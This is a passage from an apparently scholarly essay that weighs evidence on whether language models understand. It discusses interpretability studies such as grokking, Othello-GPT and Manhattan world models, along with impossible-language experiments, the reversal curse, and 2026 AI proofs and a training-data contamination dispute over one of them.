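- For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
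- It combines them with rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.
- It does this for five values of k and adds the scores. With any single k, two wrong answers score about 0.998 out of 1, but only the correct answer scores the maximum for all five.

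The researchers confirmed this account by editing the network's output. Removing the five corresponding frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else reduced the network's error measure by 70%.

They then applied the same two filters to earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, and its predictions began to improve when the researchers kept only those frequencies. Without the filter, it still failed on new pairs. After 9,400 passes, it lost the memorised answers, because training penalised large weights and the general procedure needed less weight. Its test accuracy then rose sharply.

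So for a time the network contained a general procedure but failed the test. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorised solution heavily hampered the general one. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference, which occurs when a network has learned a mechanism for solving a problem but another process inside the network disrupts it. They distinguish this from a task demand, which comes from the test.

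One objection is that interference only shows that the competence is fragile. The reply is that the competent circuit is separable, so researchers can isolate it and see that it works. The modular addition results support this reply. The filter only removed things, and it did not help during the first 1,400 passes, so it could not have supplied the answers itself.

The results don't show that interference caused the whole failure. The filtered network kept improving while the memorised answers were disappearing, so the general procedure was probably still unfinished when the network was failing. The researchers also had to analyse the finished network to learn which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically develop such measures at the end of training and apply them retroactively. Somebody examining the network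 after 5,000 passes would have found it much harder to show that it had a hidden ability.

The idea that a memorising circuit and a general one compete has also led to new predictions. According to the survey, Varma and others (2023) predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples. By Lakatos's standard, this makes the explanation progressive.

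### Different methods, same answers

Networks don't always add in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used one called the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza method adds 8 and 6 by finding the point halfway between them, which lies on the line joining 7 and 1. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, such as 11 and 3, have midpoints on that line, so the line gives the answer, 2.

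The method fails for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time and three circles together 91.4%, while the complete network was always right. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so researchers could not tell from the answers alone which method a network used. The two kinds differed in how strongly they favoured the correct answer, which in Pizza networks depended on how far apart the two numbers were.

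Millière and Rathkopf cite this work to suggest that a cruder procedure could interfere with a better one even in a fully trained network. That is possible, but the copies Zhong and colleagues describe mostly corrected one another's errors. The evidence for interference from leftover memorisation is much stronger.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The experiment rules out memorisation as the explanation for the final score, but a deflationist can still object that the network can't add modulo 114.

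### Othello-GPT

Bender and Koller doubted that a system trained on sequences of symbols could learn what the symbols are about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this doubt in a simpler setting, the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves, each written as a square such as "C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

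After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% of the time on an untrained network. The untrained network serves as a baseline because even without training it preserves some information about the moves it receives.

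Li and colleagues altered the network's activations so that the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then checked the network's preferred moves against the moves legal on the altered board, and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised games can't explain that result.

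The first probes were flexible. Simpler, linear probes had done badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. When they trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Interpreting a failed probe therefore also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, including that the researcher chose the right labels.

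They also found that from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board, so the board isn't the whole explanation. The network may have had a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the board late in the game still changed the moves correctly, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network evidently used the board as well.

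### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal moves and accurate probes are not enough to show that a model represents its subject coherently. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

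They propose two stricter tests, which use only the model's outputs:

- **Compression:** if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different positions, the model should accept continuations that are possible from one but not the other.

They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using the shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random routes.

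| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

*Legal turns are rounded; distinction is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model recognised.*

Vafa and colleagues' detour test addresses a possible inflationist objection that the shortest-route network's low distinction score might reflect its training goal more than its map. A network trained on shortest routes should reject legal turns that go the wrong way. In the test, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. With detours at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to below 70%. The random-route network still produced valid routes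 97% of the time when half its turns were random detours.

The random-route network scored 50% on compression, but very rare errors could produce that score. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and failed the pair if any one of them disagreed. If each continuation had 50 turns, a disagreement on about one turn in 2,000 would be enough to fail half the pairs. When they judged only the next turn, the same network scored 100%. But random slips don't fully explain its errors. A map reconstructed from its routes included streets with impossible directions and flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

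They also tested Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction, and it played almost perfectly after detours. A version trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and completed at most 5% of games legally with detours at 10% of moves. The stricter tests therefore support Li and colleagues' conclusion about the first version but not the second. The championship version may have done worse partly because it had far fewer games to learn from. But variety in the training data probably matters too, because in the Manhattan experiment the network trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many examples as the shortest-route network and did no better overall.

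Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to chatbots of the time, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53%.

### "Suppressed" and "only heuristics"

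Internal evidence gives each side new ways to explain away results. An inflationist can say that a failing model has the right representation but something suppresses it. A tester can often remove a task demand by changing the question, but suppression happens inside the model and may persist however the tester words the question. Without internal evidence, an inflationist could excuse any failure by claiming that the ability is suppressed. To support that claim, an inflationist should identify the circuit behind the ability and the process that disrupts it, then show that performance recovers when researchers remove the disruption.

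Probes alone can't establish that a model has knowledge its performance doesn't show. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used probes to measure language models' competence separately from their performance. It found that training models to follow instructions improved performance but changed competence little. An inflationist could take this to mean that the models had the knowledge all along. But a probe measures what information is present, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to a network's behaviour.

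A deflationist can say that an apparent world model is only a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner report that further research suggests this is true of Othello-GPT, which seems to combine many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of following one consistent procedure. They cite Vafa and colleagues in support, but the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, and if it does use heuristics, together they almost never fail.

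A model can be competent even if each of the rules it uses is imperfect. Each circle in a Pizza network gets many sums wrong, yet the whole network gets every sum right. Saying that a model uses heuristics therefore counts against its competence only if we can use that claim to predict where the model will fail. A deflationist could name unusual Othello positions in which the local rules should conflict, then test whether the model makes more illegal moves there. Othello-GPT passed a partial test of this kind, which used edits that produce impossible boards.

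Millière and Buckner mention a stricter definition of a world model, which requires a system to use the model to plan. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT tries out future moves to find a winning one, so the experiments don't show that it has a world model in this stricter sense. However, the version trained on random games was not trained to win.

### Whether the methods are too fragile

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are "too fragile" to show by themselves whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They point to the change of labels in the Othello work. A probe that seems to find what a model takes to be true might instead track what is widely believed, because the two usually coincide. They also cite a probe that was trained to detect truth in affirmative sentences but failed on negated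 ones, although later methods have overcome much of that problem.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer, for example, may build a defence on a client's innocence without believing in it. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe models across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and histories. They think behaviour should come first, but they don't reject internal methods.

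Millière and Rathkopf had already agreed that behavioural experiments are the main way to find failures. They argue that internal methods are especially suited to explaining those failures, because researchers can in principle use them to tell whether a model lacks a competent circuit or has one that something else is suppressing. This is compatible with Friedman and Duede's position. Friedman and Duede's criticism is strongest for probes and for states such as belief, which philosophers define partly by how they vary with circumstances. It is weaker against the modular addition study, where the researchers knew precisely what procedure to look for, removed parts of it and checked the results on nearly every possible question. The Manhattan networks support Friedman and Duede's wider point, since detours exposed errors that a probe had missed.

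### From small networks to large ones

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to larger models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar internal features. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. However, the models learned from Othello moves, so the result doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text form comparable representations of the world.

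Work on syllogisms is closer to the dispute over chatbots. The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. Millière and Buckner report that Kim and others found in 2025 that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that world knowledge elsewhere in the model can override it. This looks like mechanistic interference in a large model. The finding would support the inflationist's excuse for a particular wrong answer if weakening the influence of that knowledge made the model answer correctly without making it worse at other syllogisms.

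Other researchers have traced circuits in Claude as it writes rhyming couplets. Friedman and Duede explain that this method replaces parts of the model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs from the same inputs. That makes the computation easier to follow, but it adds another auxiliary hypothesis, that the replacement works the same way as the original. The Clock and Pizza networks show that networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so researchers also need to intervene on the original model.

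The evidence is much less complete for large models than for small ones. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely. For most disputed test results, nobody has identified the circuit that produced the answer.

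## Which results from 2019 to 2026 told against one side

Without a known circuit to examine, researchers have to judge most disputed results from the outside, by comparing what each side predicted with how it explained the result afterwards. Four questions help:

- Did the losing side make its prediction beforehand?
- Did anybody check the likeliest excuse independently?
- Did the losing side narrow its claim?
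- Did any assumption it added predict something new, and did researchers then find it?

A side that predicts a result has less room to reinterpret it later. After losing, a side can reasonably narrow its claim, as long as people stop citing the wider one. The last question is Lakatos's criterion for a progressive research programme.

### Bender and Koller's examples

Besides the bear emergency, Bender and Koller's 2020 paper describes an islander who invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus can reply with empty praise, but it couldn't build a catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. In another example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without sample inputs and outputs, and must then predict what a program will print. Bender and Koller thought this test plainly unfair, since the model can't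 learn from code alone what running it does.

In their most exact example, they asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", got wrong answers, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This clear prediction failed almost at once. The paper that introduced GPT-3, also from 2020, reported that the largest version got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt. With several examples, it got 100% of two-digit additions and about 80% of three-digit additions right.

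The obvious way to explain away GPT-3's correct answers was to say it had memorised the sums, but when its developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, written in two common ways, they found only 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than reciting stored answers. However, accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and 9% on five-digit ones, so GPT-3 had not learned a procedure that worked for numbers of any length. The prediction about "three plus five" was wrong, but a deflationist could still say that GPT-3 had only picked up patterns that failed on longer numbers.

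The other examples are less decisive. Later chatbots usually answer the bear emergency with sensible advice, but they may be copying it from the web, and nobody seems to have tested them on an emergency that no one had written about. No text-only system can build a catapult, so that example can't distinguish a model that knows what "rope" refers to from one that doesn't.

Later models can often work out what a short program will print. Bender and Koller had granted that a learner could get some meaning from the unit tests in real code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. General-purpose models can work out outputs without any such built-in component, which is evidence against that condition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also train many models on the results of running code.

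The argument about reference and intent survives, since correct sums were never strong evidence about either. Some deflationists made a broader prediction. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a 2022 essay in which Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun claim that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The leading models now also train on images and on rewards for solving problems, so their successes can't directly refute this claim.

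### Impossible languages

Chomsky's best-known objection to language models is that they can learn languages that children cannot, since children can acquire only languages with certain kinds of structure. No human language, for example, forms its sentences by reversing the words of another, or places a negation according to whether the word count is odd or even. If a model learned languages with such rules as easily as English, its success with English would reveal little about human language.

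Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They systematically altered English text and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. The alterations ranged from irreversible random shuffles to rules based on counting word positions, which don't look absurd but which linguists often consider impossible. The researchers tested the models at various stages of training and found that GPT-2 had more difficulty with the impossible languages than with English.

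So Chomsky's side had made its prediction beforehand and it failed. The likeliest excuse is that some of the altered languages would be harder for any learner. Ten different words can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them at random adds about 22 bits of unpredictability to a sentence, and no learner could remove it. Reversing a sentence adds none, because a sentence has the same probability whichever end one starts from:

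P(w₁)P(w₂|w₁)…P(wₙ|w₁…wₙ₋₁) = P(wₙ)P(wₙ₋₁|wₙ)…P(w₁|w₂…wₙ).

An ideal predictor would do equally well on English and on reversed English, so if GPT-2 does worse on the reversed version, that is evidence about GPT-2. Worse performance on random shuffles may only show that shuffled text is harder for any model to predict.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares how easily GPT-2 learns nine real languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). It was easier than the fully reversed version in only two of the nine languages, but easier than the version with locally shuffled words in eight. The statistical test treats related comparisons as independent and ignores the size of each difference, but most of the learning curves nearly coincided.

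*Anything Goes?* (2025) compared different languages with one another, and its result falls somewhere in between. Real languages tended to have lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than impossible ones, but the two groups overlapped, so no single cut-off would separate them. For example, Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 to predict than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

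*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tested Chomsky's prediction that language models would learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and found that GPT-2 did worse on the impossible ones. Its final error measure was 0.83 on English, 1.63 on English with an odd-and-even rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed English. This conflicts with *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, which found reversed English if anything slightly easier than English. The 2026 figures come from one training run per language, and the reported convergence points imply that each run lasted only about 140 to 170 steps, so the evidence from nine languages deserves more weight.

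Both sides have since had to settle for weaker conclusions. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a reply from the critics, points out that Kallini and colleagues' own models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, including one that Mitchell and Bowers had devised in 2020. The critics now claim that models learn "many" impossible languages just as well as real ones, which is narrower than the claim Kallini and colleagues tested and much better supported. Inflationists who took the 2024 result to show that models share human preferences among languages have to explain why reversal makes so little difference.

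One explanation is that models learn a language more easily when words that help predict each other are close together. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling separates them. This explanation fits the results on nine languages, but it was proposed after those results were known. Researchers could test it with a fixed, reversible rule that moves related words far apart. If the explanation is right, the rule should make a language much harder for a model to learn, even though it adds no randomness.

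Millière and Buckner distinguish the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data, which language models have challenged, from a more careful argument in Chomsky's tradition, the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. According to this argument, children must have innate constraints because they reliably settle on the right grammar even though the speech they hear fits many possible grammars. A model that reads far more words than any child hears does not directly challenge this argument.

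### The reversal curse

Deflationists' predictions turned out to be too strong in the two cases above, but the reversal curse went against inflationists. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not use the same fact in the form "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers invented facts to make sure that a model hadn't already seen them in both orders. GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Each invented person appeared in only one of two groups. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne".

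After this training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the exact answer about 50% of the time for the first group and 97% for the second when the question followed the trained order. When the order was reversed, it was right at most 0.1% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A similar gap appeared in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

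Inflationists had not published a prediction about reversed facts, but anyone who thought models had beliefs about the world, in something like the human sense, should have expected a model that believed Daphne Barrington directed the film to be able to say who directed it. A deflationist who thought models merely continue familiar strings would have expected the model's failure to name her.

Several excuses for the failure are easy to check. The model had learned the facts, because it answered correctly in the trained order. It could also handle the logic, since Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt. The model failed to retrieve a fact from its weights when asked in the reverse order. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, but the comparison is weak because a person who has just learned who directed a film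 can normally also name the film when given the director.

The best inflationist explanation is that the failure comes from training models to predict text from left to right. Unlike most excuses in this dispute, it has led to new predictions. If it is right, a model trained differently should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a standard left-to-right model, with GLM, whose training includes filling in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified training method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

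In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried a more general remedy. They trained models on each text forwards and then backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models given the same computing power. They explain that adding more text doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare even on the whole internet, and the training data may contain many of them in only one order. Their remedy doesn't require knowing which facts a tester will ask about, so it differs from patching a model by training it on the questions it failed.

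*Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models could often match names and descriptions in the untrained direction when a multiple-choice question showed both, but only for facts they had learned with the name first. The paper attributes this to a tendency to start recall from names. So the models had some of the knowledge but didn't retrieve it when asked an open question, which an inflationist would explain by the demands of the task. That explanation doesn't work for facts learned with the description first, where multiple choice helped little.

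The inflationist's explanation has therefore held up, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that models trained in the usual way did not store a fact in a form they could use in both directions. A philosopher might reasonably count that ability as part of believing the fact. The result is much weaker evidence that no language model could store facts this way. It also comes from particular models, but a tester can check a current one by inventing new facts and running the same experiment in an afternoon.

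### What the 2026 proofs exclude

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Three of these proofs are relevant to the arguments used to explain away language models' successes.

- **Navier–Stokes blowup:** the Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point of infinite speed, in finite time. The proof adds a smooth outside force to the fluid.
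- **The Unique Games Conjecture:** imagine colouring the points of a network in which each link has a rule matching every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where none obeys more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means, roughly, that no fast method exists unless P = NP. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October.
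- **VP ≠ VNP:** the determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For large grids, computers can find the determinant quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives the bounds for the last of these in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k. The number of steps therefore grows faster than any polynomial, though the proofs don't show that it grows as fast as 2ⁿ, roughly what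 the best known method needs.

All these proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Fluent prose and a plausible conclusion don't help a proof pass this check. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, but no result with a certificate did.

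The other standard excuse, that the model was repeating a stored solution, fails because nobody had published a solution to any of the three.

### A contamination charge in a new form

That argument assumes that nobody's unpublished solution was in the data either, which was disputed in the case of Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related equations using several AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training.

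OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it became public. It first said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before the proof could not have influenced the model. If so, the pair's main breakthrough, on 15 August, could not have reached the model through training, though earlier drafts might have.

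This charge of contamination needs to be as precise as any other. In September, Buckmaster and Alpöge released proofs of blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and for two other systems. An exact copy of those proofs would not have been a proof for Navier–Stokes. At most, it would have given the model a strategy. OpenAI also says that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. Outsiders can compare the proofs, but they can't search OpenAI's training data, which would settle the matter.

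According to the timeline that Willison quotes, OpenAI launched its effort after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. The agents reached their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it helped by giving the company a reason to use a great deal of computing power. Buckmaster also says that a team at OpenAI guided the work and set the model easier problems first. These facts affect how much credit the model deserves for working alone, but they don't mean that it recited the proof.

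Nobody has made a comparable charge against the other two proofs. Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own while rumours of the Unique Games proof were circulating. People were evidently making progress in the area, but a milestone is not a proof of the conjecture that a model could have stored.

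### What the proofs leave open

A deflationist can still say that the systems recombined known methods, and there is good evidence for some recombination. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for building an object that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson considers the steps before it highly nontrivial. The two companies' proofs also look similar, as one would expect if the ingredients were already in the literature.

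The work on fluids builds more clearly on earlier research. In September, Tao (2026) described how Buckmaster and Alpöge had extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, lets the larger motion amplify them until they dominate, and repeats the step. Earlier results had needed a rough outside force, but Buckmaster and Alpöge managed with a smooth one. Some mathematicians think using any outside force avoids the real problem, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a "controversial loophole" in the rules for the prize.

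In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Navier–Stokes argument as following an expected path of building an approximate solution numerically, then proving that an exact one lies nearby. Since two mathematicians directed that work, it is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone.

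The Unique Games proof fits the recombination story less well. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought the proof introduced "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the field had been using, but she also complained of irrelevant citations and of earlier results used without justification. The paper was so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. When asked what the central construction achieved, OpenAI's Astra model answered by combining claims from all over the paper. These are one expert's impressions after a day, but she is well placed to recognise a familiar method.

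"It only recombined known methods" is also a weak excuse unless the deflationist says which combinations a model cannot produce, since most human proofs combine known methods too. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who expects models to succeed on problems similar to their training examples and to fail reliably on others. Moshkovitz's reaction suggests that the Unique Games construction is very different from anything in the training data, but nobody had agreed beforehand on how to measure similarity.

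Another explanation is that the systems searched through a huge number of attempts and kept whatever a checker accepted. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. But a checker can only reject wrong steps, so something still has to propose the right ones. If a proof needed 1,000 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try, so the model's suggestions must have been far better than chance. Lean verification of the Navier–Stokes proof also came afterwards and took another 17 hours. But agents may have checked one another's arguments along the way, and a large search with frequent checks can make an unreliable reasoner look very capable, as voting did for the million-move puzzle.

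Knowing how the system failed would help in judging this. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. One solution is more impressive if the system failed sensibly on the rest than if it produced thousands of confident false proofs that the checks rejected.

Finally, the proofs can't persuade anyone who holds that no performance counts as evidence of understanding. If understanding means recovering a speaker's intent, as Bender and Koller define it, a correct proof is almost irrelevant. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer raised the separate possibility that any assessment might contain statistical correlations subtle enough to let very large models perform almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. It is hard to see how a correlation in existing text could contain the proof of an open problem. If one could, it would be important to answer Mitchell and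 Krakauer's own question of whether it would still make sense to call such a correlation "spurious".

### Which deflationists lost

In the title of his post about the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and three co-authors applied to language models in 2021. The phrase covers at least two claims. The proofs count heavily against the claim that models can only stitch together things people have already written, but they barely affect the claim that models produce text without connecting it to meaning.

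The two claims differ in how probable they make the proofs. A system that could only repeat and reword text would almost never solve an unsolved problem, but one that could reason formally without understanding meaning might well have found the same proofs.

Few deflationists predicted that AI would not prove theorems like these, so most have no failed prediction to retract. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics greet each achievement by saying that nobody ever denied it was possible, then name another that would change their minds. The complaint is fair against a sceptic who did deny it, but less fair when one sceptic made the old claim and another makes the new one. Checking which is the case requires knowing who made each claim and when. Inflationists also made few dated predictions about these problems, so they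 can't count every success as a confirmed forecast.

Some deflationists have cited mathematicians for support, but the best-known statement is about mathematicians' own understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They accept that models can now solve major problems, but object that rushing out answers harms the slow work of explaining and teaching ideas. They don't discuss whether the models understand the proofs.

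In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a theorem is true. They argue that a problem isn't really solved without both. Until recently, logical proofs were also intelligible, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without first grasping its main ideas. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge obtained from an Anthropic model in November, 17.4 million lines of Lean with no readable version, shows that a logical proof can now exist without an intelligible one.

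A deflationist could apply this to models by arguing that a proof is good evidence of understanding in a person only because of how people find proofs. The point is sound, and it weakens the inference that a model understands a theorem because it proved it. But a system may be able to follow its own proof even if people can't. A better test would be to ask the system which of the theorem's assumptions could be dropped, or where the proof would fail if a definition were changed, and then check its answers in Lean.

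### The results compared

The table lists these cases alongside the earlier ones. A result "separated the views" if it was much more probable under one view than the other and a check had ruled out the main excuse. It "separated some versions" if it was evidence against a strong form of one view but not against a narrower form. Both sides "absorbed" it if each can still explain it about as well as before. Where nobody published a prediction, the table gives the one that each view implies.

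| Result | Inflationist prediction | Deflationist prediction | Excuse checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on arguments and HANS, 2019 | Success survives without the cues | Success disappears | New items too hard: people did well on HANS, and BERT fell far below chance | Separated the views, for BERT |
| GPT-3 and small sums, 2020 | A text-trained model can add | No pure language model can complete "three plus five" | Stored sums: under 1% of three-digit additions turned up in the data | Separated some versions |
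| The bear emergency, 2020 onwards | Sensible advice | No useful advice | None: the web contains similar advice | Absorbed by both |
| Othello-GPT, 2022–24 | The network tracks the board | It learns only which moves follow which | Memorised games: editing the network to represent impossible boards changed its moves correctly | Separated some versions |
| The reversal curse, 2023–24 | A fact learned one way works both ways | It works only in the trained order | Facts not learned: models answered in the trained order | Separated some versions |
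| The grammar dispute, 2023–24 | Models have learned the rules | They have not | Question format: probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence | Separated some versions |
| GSM1k, 2024 | Similar scores on new problems | A large drop | New problems harder: people solved them about as fast | Separated some versions |
| Impossible languages, 2024–26 | Real languages are easier | All are equally easy | Altered text less predictable: reversal removes this excuse, and most of the gap | Separated some versions |
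| Apple's puzzles, 2025 | Models succeed once limits are lifted | They fail with room to spare | Output length: it can't explain failures at eight disks, but slips might | Absorbed by both |
| The proofs of 2026 | Models can find new, valid arguments | They can only reuse stored ones | Invalid steps: Lean. Leaked drafts: disputed for Navier–Stokes only | Separated some versions |

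## What a fair advance commitment would contain

Many of these disputes would have been easier to judge if both sides had written down, before the test, what they expected and how they would explain an unexpected result. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried this in their own disputes, and a few people have tried something similar with bets about AI. None of these attempts produced a clear loser, and the reasons are useful to anyone designing a commitment about language models.

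### Adversarial collaboration

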